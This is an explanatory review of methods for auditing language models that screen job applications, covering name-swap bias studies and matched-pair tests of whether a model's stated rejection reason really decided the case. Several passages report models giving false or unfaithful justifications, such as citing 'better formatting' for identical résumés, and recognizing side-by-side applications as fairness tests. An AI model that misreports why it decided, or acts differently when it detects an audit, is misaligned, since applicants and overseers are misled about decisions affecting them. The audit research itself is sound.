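# Testing the reasons language models give for screening decisions with matched pairs of applications

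## What is a paired-résumé audit, and how is it run on language models?

Some employers use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to sort job applications. The model receives a job description and a résumé, recommends shortlisting or rejection, and can add a sentence or two of explanation. Suppose a company is hiring a software engineer, and the model rejects one applicant with the explanation that the résumé shows no experience with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. But it shortlists another applicant whose résumé shows no SQL experience either.

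Perhaps the explanation was untrue and the first applicant was rejected for another reason. Or the explanation may have been true, and the second applicant had other strengths, such as five more years of experience, that made up for the gap. This defence, the trade-off excuse, is hard to rule out when the applicants are two different people, because they will always differ in more than one way. A better comparison would use applications that differ in only one thing. Social scientists have been sending such applications to employers for more than fifty years, mostly to detect discrimination.

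### Auditing employers

In a correspondence audit, or paired-résumé audit, researchers send out pairs of fictitious applications that differ in one feature and compare the responses. British researchers used the method from 1970 onward to study the treatment of minorities. In the United States, researchers more often sent pairs of actors to apply in person. Even actors carefully matched for height, dialect and hairstyle still differed from each other, and they knew what the study was for. They also cost so much that studies used few pairs, so one badly matched pair could drive a result.

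Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by sending employers written résumés. They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. Each résumé was used in a different city from its owner's, so a Boston job seeker's résumé went to Chicago employers with the schools and companies replaced by Chicago ones. The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s to find first names that were distinctively Black or distinctively White. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many respondents did not associate with the expected race.

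For each suitable newspaper ad, they usually sent four résumés, two from the stronger pool and two from the weaker. Within each pair, they randomly chose which résumé carried a Black-sounding name and which a White-sounding one. Across 4,870 résumés sent in response to more than 1,300 ads, those with White-sounding names received callbacks (invitations to interview) 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

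Each employer received four different résumés, since an employer would notice the same résumé under two names. Names were assigned at random, so over many ads the same résumé sometimes carried one kind of name and sometimes the other, and differences in quality cancelled out. They did not cancel out within a single ad. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of ads, nearly always by calling nobody. They favoured White names in 8.4% and Black names in 3.5%. Some of the employers who favoured Black names presumably just preferred the résumés those names were on. The experiment therefore supports a strong claim about how employers behave on average, but only a weak claim about any particular rejection.

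Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, narrowed that gap by testing the same companies repeatedly. They chose 108 large firms and aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name per pair, and left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. In total, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White-sounding names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of 2.1 points after adjustment for other features of the applications. The repeated tests also allowed the researchers to assess individual firms, and they identified 23 as discriminating against Black applicants, allowing for about one false alarm in twenty. These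 findings describe a company's conduct across many jobs, so they cannot show why a particular application failed.

### Swapping names in front of a model

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the design to language models, using real job applications. They obtained applicants' files for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar cues throughout. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote a summary of each candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

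The models rated women moderately above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately above White ones. The researchers ran follow-up checks only on GPT-3.5, where the pattern held when they reworded the instructions, left out the prose summary, or supplied the résumé without the interview. In the journal version of the work, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the pattern comes from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try to correct biases, among other things.

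Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, stayed closer to the field experiments. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, sampled to resemble the firms that Kline and colleagues had studied, and built four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The researchers tested fourteen models from eight developers on the full set, showing each model one profile at a time and instructing it to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word, yes or no.

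Most pairs in such an experiment carry no information about the gap, because both members get the same answer. What counts is the discordant pairs, those whose two members receive different decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the White-named profile in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named one in 443. The difference, 510 pairs out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Six of the fourteen models show the range:

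| Model | Released | Share of yes answers | White minus Black gap, in points (95% interval) | Pairs with yes for the White name only | Pairs with yes for the Black name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 |
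| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 |

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant gap in either direction. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for testing fourteen models at once. Gao and colleagues interpret the findings as a reversal between generations of models.

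The finding about the later models looks fairly solid, given how many developers it covers. The "before" half of the reversal is much shakier, because it rests on GPT-3.5-turbo alone. That model said yes to nine applicants in ten, which is an odd way to screen anybody, and Gaebler and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 leaning the other way when it rated teachers from 1 to 5. Either the different applications or the different form of question might account for the conflict. (Gao and colleagues also describe the model's 2.12 points as larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6. The published figure from Kline and colleagues is 2.1, so the two are about equal.)

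In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how the form of the question affects an audit's results. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, name-swapped applications for jobs, loans and emergency care, and asked for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. For job applications, the yes-or-no gap between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. They did not find that switching from rating to ranking reversed the direction of bias, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reversal. The order of the list did shift the rankings. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study.

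### What changes when the subject is a model

GPT-oss-120b's overall gap in the table is close to zero, yet it gave different answers to the two members of 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total. The names may have decided those cases, in both directions about equally, or the model might have changed its answer just as often if it had received the identical profile twice.

Gao and colleagues could not separate these, because they ran each profile once. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also used a temperature of zero in *Can AI Judge You?*, a study of four models screening 210 résumés, but ran every résumé 20 times to allow for variation between calls. Repeated runs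 show how often the answer changes when the application stays the same, and an edit has to change the answer more often than that to count as having an effect. No employer would read the same résumé 20 times, so repetition is probably the biggest advantage of testing a model, because it lets researchers look for an effect in an individual case.

Repetition only works if the model has no record of the previous attempt, and by default it has none. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its programming interface as stateless, meaning that the caller has to send any earlier conversation again with each new request. (A beta feature, message threads, does keep a conversation for some minutes, so an experimenter should leave it off.) An experimenter can therefore send the two versions of an application seconds apart, identical except for the edit, without disguising one as a different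 person's résumé.

A model that sees both versions at once may recognize the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran placed four copies of one application side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ties are therefore very little evidence of how the same models would treat applicants who arrive one by one.

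Audits of language models are also easier to run at scale. The race comparison by Gao and colleagues collected more than 670,000 yes-or-no decisions, about eight times the number of applications in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, and nobody had to check voicemail for employers' replies. Writing the matched résumés now takes the most work. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, used language models for that step too, producing 100 base candidates and nine altered versions of each. However, a model that rewrites a résumé may change more than the experimenter wanted.

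Finally, a model will give a reason when asked, but the name-swap audits made almost no use of this. Gao and colleagues forbade any explanation, and Vohra and Ravikiran accepted only numbers. Gaebler and colleagues collected a paragraph on every candidate, mainly because writing it tends to improve the rating that follows, but they analysed the rating.

### Stated reasons, interfaces and cutoffs

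A stated reason is the factor a model gives for accepting or rejecting an applicant, such as "no SQL experience". The reason is faithful if that factor influenced the decision. A reason can be sensible, relevant to the job and correct about the résumé but still be unfaithful, if the model would have rejected the applicant anyway because of another factor.

Researchers who study model explanations more generally use closely related definitions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) finds the concepts in a question that most affect the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to mention a piece of inserted text if, and only if, inserting it changes the decision. The "only if" half applies to the rejected engineer, because it rules out citing a reason that made no difference. Leaving out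 something that did make a difference is a separate failure, covered by the "if" half. Both definitions depend on whether the answer changes when the factor does, and leave open what happens inside the model.

Whether a model's answer changes between the two résumés in a pair depends partly on the kind of answer it has to give. Roy and colleagues call this the decision interface, and they compared six: a choice between shortlisting and rejecting, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of which qualifications the résumé documents, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. The choice of interface can hide an effect completely. For a backend engineering job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model shortlisted both versions every time when it could only shortlist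 or reject.

The likely explanation is that applicants are shortlisted if their overall assessment is above a cutoff. A missing skill can lower the assessment by a dozen points and still leave it above the cutoff. In some systems the employer sets the cutoff, and that choice can change which racial groups pass more often. When Gaebler and colleagues converted GPT-3.5's ratings of the unaltered applications into pass or fail, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants with a pass mark of 5. White applicants passed more often with a pass mark of 4, and the groups were nearly level at 3, though the estimates at the higher marks were imprecise.

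When a model answers only yes or no, researchers cannot see a cutoff and can only infer one. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's acceptances from its rejections, and found 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for another model and 73 for the remaining two. The fit was close for the first two models but rough for the two at 73, where the best cutoff reached a balanced accuracy of only about 80%, so a single cutoff simplifies how some models decide.

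### From what should not matter to what the model said did

A name-swap audit changes something that should not affect the decision, so the hoped-for result is no difference, and a changed decision counts against whoever made it. To test a stated reason, the experimenter instead changes the thing the model gave as its ground for rejection, which should affect the decision. If the experimenter adds SQL to the rejected engineer's résumé and leaves every other line alone, we would expect the decision, or at least the score, to change. If neither does, that needs explaining.

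Correspondence audits have varied job-relevant details before. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, though the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The stronger résumés differed from the weaker ones in several ways at once, including more experience, fewer gaps in employment, extra computer skills and an e-mail address, and no employer had told the researchers which of these it cared about. When a model gives lack of SQL as its reason for rejecting someone, the experimenter knows which line of the résumé to change.

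## How can other strengths excuse an unevenly applied reason?

The rejected engineer and the shortlisted one both lacked SQL experience. Rejecting only one of them is more suspicious if the screener does not let other strengths make up for a missing skill.

### Adding merits up or ruling people out

In a compensatory judgement, merits add up and offset one another. The screener gives each qualification a weight, adds the weights of the qualifications the applicant has, and shortlists anyone whose total is above the cutoff:

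score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here b is a starting score, each w is the weight of a qualification, and each x is 1 if the applicant has that qualification and 0 if not. An applicant who doesn't get the 6 points for SQL can reach the same score with any other qualifications worth 6 points.

In a non-compensatory judgement, a missing requirement excludes the applicant whatever else is on the résumé. A hospital won't interview an unlicensed surgeon, however good the references are. Many employers combine this with compensatory judgement, first ruling out applicants who lack something essential and then adding up the merits of the rest.

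The word "required" in a job advertisement doesn't determine which kind of judgement a model will make. For example, Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications without changing MiniMax-M3's decision, so the model can't have been treating those three as essential. A model can also give different weights to qualifications on the same list. When Roy and colleagues estimated how far each one moved a model's score, the effects differed between required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, and between preferred qualifications in 27.

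Employers often don't state how much weight each criterion carries. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a word like "qualified" has several legitimate readings, and that a model asked to apply it settles on one, which may replace the employer's criteria with the model's. Their argument is conceptual, but it raises the practical problem that a decision can't be checked against weights nobody wrote down.

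### The excuse, premise by premise

Suppose a screener rejects applicant A for lacking SQL and shortlists applicant B, who lacks it too. A full version of the trade-off excuse needs five premises:

1. Lacking SQL costs an applicant points but doesn't exclude anyone.
2. It cost A and B the same number of points.
3. B had strengths that A lacked, and the screener would have given anyone else the same credit for them.
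4. Those strengths lifted B above the cutoff.
5. A fell below the cutoff, and would have passed with SQL.

If all five are true, the defence is sound. The screener held both applicants to one standard, and A lost the place because of the missing skill. Few applicants have everything an employer asks for, so much of screening is weighing each person's gaps against their strengths.

This excuse is inconsistent with the claim that SQL was essential, because an essential requirement would have ruled out B too.

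Anyone with the two résumés can check that B had led a project and A hadn't. The other premises are about weights, which don't appear in any document. People who make the excuse also tend to leave out the last premise. "B had leadership experience" explains why B passed, but it doesn't show that SQL had anything to do with A's rejection. A screener can nearly always find some strength to cite, whether or not it affected the decision.

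### Two screeners with the same scores

In this example, comparing applicants A and B can reveal little. The cutoff is 65, and neither applicant has SQL. A also has an employment gap and no leadership experience, while B has led a project and has no gap.

Screener 1 starts everyone at 60 points and adds 6 for SQL and 9 for leadership. Screener 2 starts everyone at 69, subtracts 9 for a career gap and ignores SQL.

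| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Screener 1 | 60 + 0 + 0 = 60, rejected | 60 + 0 + 9 = 69, shortlisted |
| Screener 2 | 69 − 9 = 60, rejected | 69 − 0 = 69, shortlisted |

Both screeners give A the same reason, a lack of SQL. When A points out that B also lacked SQL, both reply that B had led a project.

This explanation is true if Screener 1 gives it, since SQL would have taken A to 66 and leadership took B to 69. It is incomplete, though, because leadership would also have got A through, and lacking it lowered A's score more than lacking SQL did. The same explanation is entirely false if Screener 2 gives it, because Screener 2 decided on the basis of the career gap and gave no weight to SQL or leadership.

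We can't distinguish the honest screener from the other one by comparing A with B. The two screeners' scores for each applicant are identical, so their decisions would be identical at any cutoff. Neither applicant has SQL, so the weight of SQL drops out when we subtract one applicant's score from the other's. Under Screener 1's formula, B would lead A by 9 points whether SQL were worth 6 points, 30, or nothing.

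More applicants would help somewhat. Suppose applicant C has no SQL, has led a project and has a career gap. Screener 1 gives C 69 and Screener 2 gives C 60, which shows that Screener 2's explanation about leadership is false. But because C also lacks SQL, these scores don't show how much SQL is worth to either screener. For that we need an applicant who has SQL, and in a real pool such a person will probably differ from A in other ways too, such as having held more data jobs or having a more technical degree. We can avoid those differences by comparing A's application with a copy that adds SQL and changes nothing else. Screener 1 would score the copy at 66 and Screener 2 would score it at 60.

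The cutoff also matters. If the employer raised it to 70, Screener 1 would have to reject everyone without SQL, including B, whom it had shortlisted, because it can give them at most 69. SQL would then be essential even though its weight hadn't changed.

### People can move the weights

Screener 2 contains a fixed rule that its explanation misreports. Human evaluators may instead change how much a qualification counts depending on who has it. The trade-off excuse would then sound right for each decision on its own, but its premise that everyone gets the same credit for the same strength would be false. Psychologists have tested this in people, but their findings don't show that language models behave the same way.

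Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, ran six studies of hiring and college admissions that covered gender and race. Participants whose choices favoured one group justified them by inflating the value of the qualifications on which their preferred candidate was stronger. Norton and colleagues call this casuistry, specious reasoning that makes a biased choice look principled. They argue that it made participants appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. If so, a person can sincerely offer the trade-off excuse and still be wrong about why they chose a candidate.

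Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, reported three experiments on how bias enters an evaluation. In the formula above, a biased evaluator could misjudge the x's, seeing a man as tougher than a woman with the same record. Or the evaluator could see both applicants accurately and adjust the w's, giving toughness a large weight because the man happens to have it. For the stereotypically male job of police chief, the experiments pointed to the weights. The applicant's gender didn't affect how participants perceived the applicant's characteristics, but it did change how important they said qualities such as toughness or communication skills were for the job, in the male applicant's favour. Participants who shifted their criteria this way also tended to see themselves as more objective.

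In the third experiment, the bias disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This result is the most relevant of the three to the trade-off excuse, because it suggests that being free to change how much each criterion counted helped produce the biased choice. If participants had simply picked the man and justified it later, fixing the criteria in advance might not have changed their choice.

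The evidence for this is weaker than it looked in 2005. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, ran a much more powerful study using materials from the first of the 2005 experiments and from a 2007 follow-up. The original effects did not replicate, and some reversed. Male evaluators slightly favoured female candidates, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed no consistent preference. Gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but towards the female candidates' qualifications.

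Of the 194 scientists Tierney and colleagues asked to forecast the results, 184 wrongly predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. Participants may now recognize this kind of study and overcorrect to avoid looking sexist. Consistent with this, those who had taken part in similar research tended to favour women. Attitudes may also have changed in the fifteen years between the studies. But the original samples were small, and it's quite possible that the 2005 pattern was partly due to chance.

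The replication didn't repeat the experiment in which participants fixed their criteria first. The same article contains some indirect support for fixing criteria first, from a study of how parents and prospective parents judge research on day care. Participants who had made no commitment tended to reject the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs about whether home care or day care was better for children. This tendency disappeared among participants who had to say in advance whether they trusted random assignment or statistical matching more. So writing the criteria down first looks like a sensible precaution, though the direct evidence that it works in hiring comes from a single experiment in a series with small samples.

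These studies still support the fairly modest claim that people can adjust how much weight they give different strengths to cover for another motive, and may not notice that they're doing it. They don't show how often this happens in hiring or whom it favours.

### Do language models shift their criteria?

A language model could resemble Screener 2 for reasons unrelated to human self-deception if something it never mentions affects its decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations and found that their hiring decisions systematically favored female and Black candidates and disadvantaged disabled ones. The racial result matches most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested but not those that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so the size of the influence probably depends on the models and the set-up,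 but a hidden influence is a realistic possibility.

Equal hiring rates wouldn't rule out an unevenly applied reason. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models that corresponds to a candidate's expertise. Strengthening or weakening such a pattern changed how often the models hired. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates scored higher on this internal measure than rejected ones, while the Llama models relied on other attributes. The internal signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups even where the models' behaviour did not directly show a difference.

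Models also sometimes invent the compensating strength. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified résumés and allowed them to abstain from choosing. In some justifications, the models acknowledged that the two candidates were equally qualified but chose one for a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. This resembles the casuistry that Norton and colleagues described, but it is easier to catch because readers can check the claim against the résumés. They could not use the résumés to detect a model that cited a real strength but misstated how much weight it gave that strength.

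Researchers have to estimate the weights to find out whether the weights themselves change. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) estimated them for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, using synthetic profiles modelled on those of a large European freelance marketplace where the model was already in use. They chose a handful of values for each attribute, including skills, years of experience, reputation, daily rate and a name signalling gender and ethnicity. Combining these values in every possible way gave 10,800 profiles for full-stack developers, and the researchers paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini scored all 172,800 pairings three times, giving each a hiring probability on a ten-point scale.

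This is called a full factorial design. In a real pool, people with more experience also tend to have better reputations and higher rates, which made applicants like A and B uninformative. In this design, each attribute appears equally often with every value of the others, so the average difference between profiles with and without it is the effect of that attribute alone.

Gemini turned out to be strongly compensatory. A plain weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in its scores. A more flexible statistical method that can detect exceptions and interactions only raised this to 93%. Compared with a strong reference profile, a freelancer lost up to 0.6 points for an off-target daily rate and 0.5 for wanting remote work on an on-site project. The penalties for lacking experience, reputation or the right skills were:

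| What the freelancer lacked | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Enough years of experience | −2.25 |
| Any reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| The required skills, having quite different ones | −0.7 |
| The required skills, having a close substitute | −0.3 |

All the projects required Node.js, a technology for running JavaScript on servers. Yet by these weights, a freelancer with quite different skills and a full reputation would score half a point higher than one who knew Node.js but was new to the platform. The trade-off excuse would fairly describe that result, but it wouldn't apply to every case. Too little experience lowered the score more than having the wrong skills and no reputation combined, and exceeding the required experience added only 0.07 points. With a high cutoff, experience would act much like a strict requirement.

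The experiment may make Gemini look more compensatory than it is, because all the profiles were at least minimally relevant to the projects. It could not show whether the model would reject a freelancer with no programming skills regardless of other strengths.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested directly for shifting criteria by checking whether the weights differed between groups, and they did. A male freelancer with an Arabic-sounding name lost 0.071 fewer points for too little experience than one with a European name, and 0.068 more for having no reputation. Women lost more points for a low daily rate and fewer for a lack of experience. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups.

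That seems too strong. The two shifts for Arabic-sounding names are about 3% and 6% of the penalties concerned, and with so many scored pairings, even tiny differences are statistically detectable. A shift of 0.07 on a ten-point scale would change the outcome only for an applicant already almost exactly at the cutoff. For this model, the premise that everyone gets the same credit for the same strength is close to true, at least across the groups in the experiment.

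The weights also varied with the project. Gemini penalized inexperience more heavily when the client was a large company, and gave more weight to skills and reputation when the work was remote. An employer could defend both differences, since jobs have different requirements. A fair check on the trade-off excuse therefore has to compare applicants for the same job. It should also use the same decision interface, because skills and socio-demographic characteristics counted for more when Gemini ranked profiles side by side than when it scored them individually.

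These results come from a single, fairly old model given tidy profiles in French, and other models may well behave differently. Gemini wrote a short explanation with each score, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not systematically compare these explanations with the weights they found. They quote only a few that fit. For example, a preference for part-time work made almost no difference, and one explanation described the schedule as negotiable. If an explanation attributed a low score to missing skills when a poor reputation had lowered it most, their analysis would not have shown the mismatch.

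## How does a matched pair test one stated reason?

Hoffmann and colleagues needed 172,800 pairings to estimate how one model weighed its criteria. Checking a single stated reason takes much less work, because it mostly involves editing one application and asking the model again.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate the idea with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They showed it the résumé of someone with a biology degree and asked whether this person was a good fit for a senior software engineering job. The model answered no. Told to edit the résumé by five words or fewer so that its answer would become yes, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then showed it the edited résumé in a new session, and it answered yes. The edit amounted to a claim that the degree was the problem,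 and the claim held up. (The résumé was only an illustration. Their main experiments used film reviews, multiple-choice questions and pairs of passages.)

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, apply the same idea to models that answer questions about pictures. They treat the model's explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis, edit the picture to alter the things the explanation mentions, and check whether the answer and explanation change to match. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) points out that because each edit comes from the model's own explanation, it's harder for developers to train a model to pass this test than one with a fixed list of edits.

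### The procedure

For a screening decision, the test has eight steps.

1. Record the decision, the reason and the exact prompt. Models often give no usable reason unless someone asks for one. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had open models answer factual questions by choosing among short profiles of films and people. In a pilot, the models named something missing from a rejected profile 20.8% of the time without prompting and 72.5% of the time when asked. Their accuracy stayed at about 68% either way.

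2. Extract the cited factor, and check that the applicant really lacks it. "No SQL experience" is specific enough to test, while "insufficient technical depth" could mean almost anything. About 32% of the specific complaints that Rastogi collected were about something the profile did contain. In such a case there is nothing to repair, and we already know the reason is wrong.

3. Decide what the reason claims. The missing skill could be a strict requirement, a decisive gap, or one consideration among several.

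4. Write down what should happen if the claim is true, before running anything.

5. Build the twin. For a rejection, make a repair edit. For a shortlisting, remove the strength that the model cited. One of the résumés that Roy and colleagues built has a line about designing PostgreSQL tables and writing SQL queries for operational reports. Removing SQL from it means removing PostgreSQL too, because PostgreSQL is a SQL database. A repair edit should go into the description of a job the applicant already has, since a new job would also add experience.

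6. Check that nothing else changed. The researchers behind *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* read 80 of their machine-written pairs and removed four with errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top. Software can do some of this. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, automatically discarded any rewritten résumé that had lost a required fact or gained a new skill, which removed 5 of 510. Rastogi ran eight automatic checks on every set of edits, but two of them turned out to test less than intended, so it's worth reading at least a sample.

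7. Ask again in a fresh session, several times, with the same prompt, settings and decision interface. Madsen and colleagues warn that within one conversation, a model may say yes only because someone has just asked it to produce a yes. Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt for all their applications, with the job posting first, then the profile, then the question. Here the prompt should also keep the request for a reason, because writing an explanation can itself shift the decision.

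8. Compare the twin's results with those of the original and of the control edits.

### What the reason claims

The reason "no SQL experience" leaves unclear how much the gap mattered. It could mean that nobody without SQL experience can have the job, that A would have passed with it, or only that the gap counted against A. In 15.7% of the cases that Rastogi tested, the model merely ranked the rejected candidate below its choice, without identifying anything as missing.

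Each claim needs its own edit and prediction:

| Claim | Edit | Predicted result | What a miss would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody without SQL can pass | Remove SQL from a shortlisted applicant who has it | Rejection | SQL isn't a strict requirement |
| A would have passed with SQL | Add SQL to A | Shortlisting | The missing SQL didn't decide A's case by itself |
| Lacking SQL counted against A | Add SQL to A | A higher score, or more frequent shortlisting | There's no sign that SQL mattered for A |
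| B's leadership made up for lacking SQL | Remove leadership from B | Rejection | B would have passed without it |

Adding SQL to A would be a poor test of whether SQL is a strict requirement, because an applicant can meet a strict requirement and still not get an interview. A surgeon needs a licence, for example, but having one doesn't guarantee an interview.

The claim that A would have passed with SQL is the easiest to test, and it is probably what most rejected applicants take the reason to mean. Testing the weaker claim, that lacking SQL counted against A, requires a score. Suppose Screener 1 gave A 60 points, the cutoff was 65, and SQL was worth 3. Adding SQL would raise A's score to 63, so A would still fail, even though lacking SQL did count against A.

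If the wording doesn't settle which claim the model is making, the experimenter can ask the model in the original session, after the decision, whether A would have passed with SQL. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a similar question. It showed models a transcript in which the prompt contained a hint, and asked whether the answer would change without it. Training on the results of such experiments made the models' predictions substantially more accurate, so an untrained model's prediction is poor evidence of what would actually happen, but it does commit the model to a definite claim. If that isn't possible, the modest reading is probably the fairest default, since a reason that fails even that test is seriously in doubt.

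Writing down the prediction first stops the experimenter from choosing how to interpret the stated reason after seeing the result. Otherwise, a changed decision could be taken to show that the gap was decisive, and an unchanged one that it was only one consideration, so no result could count against the reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its whole test on prediction. If an explanation is faithful, observers who have seen it should predict the model's behavior on related inputs better than observers who haven't.

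That comparison is a stricter test than the matched pair. Someone who had read only the job advertisement would also guess that adding SQL helps. If it does help, the stated reason was true, but it may add little to what we could have guessed from the advertisement.

### The two screeners again

Screener 1 adds 6 points for SQL and 9 for leadership, while Screener 2 ignores both and subtracts 9 for a career gap. Both gave A 60 and B 69, but four twins tell them apart:

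| Twin | Screener 1 | Screener 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A with SQL added | 66, shortlisted | 60, rejected |
| B with leadership removed | 60, rejected | 69, shortlisted |
| A with leadership added | 69, shortlisted | 60, rejected |
| B with SQL added | 75, shortlisted | 69, shortlisted |

Adding SQL to A tests the reason for the rejection. Screener 1 changes its decision, as its explanation implied, and Screener 2 doesn't.

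The other three twins test the rest of the trade-off excuse. Removing leadership from B shows whether leadership was why B passed. Adding it to A shows whether A would have received the same credit for it. Under Screener 1, A gains 9 points with leadership, the same number B loses without it. Adding SQL to B shows whether lacking it lowered both applicants' scores by the same amount.

This last twin is easy to overlook. A third screener might deduct 6 points from A for lacking SQL but nothing from B. The reason stated for A would pass its test, since adding SQL would raise A's score from 60 to 66. But the screener would be applying the reason unevenly, which was the original complaint. B passes with or without SQL, so only B's scores would reveal this.

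### Why other strengths can't explain the difference

A and the twin have the same other strengths, so if the model rejects A and shortlists the twin, the trade-off excuse can't explain the difference. It must come from the edit or from noise.

In terms of the weighted sum, B's score minus A's contains a term for every qualification on which they differ. For the twin, all but one of those terms cancel:

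score(A with SQL) − score(A) = w(SQL)

We don't need to know any of the other weights. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* relies on the similar principle that a candidate with all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more should win. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a set of benchmarks that includes CV screening, likewise defines the effect of one factor on one decision as the model's output for the edited text minus its output for the original.

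The first premise restates the excuse. The second, that the other strengths are the same, is true of the text, but it is less certain that the model infers the same strengths from it. A line about SQL might also make A look more senior. This uncertainty is one of the argument's two weak points. Toker and colleagues deliberately let a change in one factor alter the factors that depend on it, as it would in life. That suits their purpose, but here it would make the excuse possible again, because the twin would have other new strengths too.

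The third premise, that only the edit or noise could be responsible, holds if the model and its settings stay the same. A provider might update the model between requests, so it's sensible to alternate requests for the original and the twin. The edit could also affect the decision apart from the fact it adds, since any new sentence might do so.

An unchanged decision also doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. A may have had a second disqualifying problem, or SQL may have counted for too little to reach the cutoff. But with a fixed cutoff, B's leadership can't explain the twin's rejection. The remaining explanation is that A was too weak in other respects, which contradicts any earlier claim in the screener's output that A would have passed with SQL.

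Madsen and colleagues also consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. That possibility matters for judging what a model is capable of, but it matters less to a rejected applicant, who received one particular explanation. Madsen and colleagues still regard even one prompt wording that produces unfaithful explanations as a significant problem.

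### What each control rules out

Rerunning the unedited application checks whether chance alone could have changed the decision. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 times on each of a set of résumé prompts and selected eight on which its answer varied. On those eight, it recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. If the model rejected such an applicant the first time, an edit with no effect would still seem to reverse the decision in nearly half of retries.

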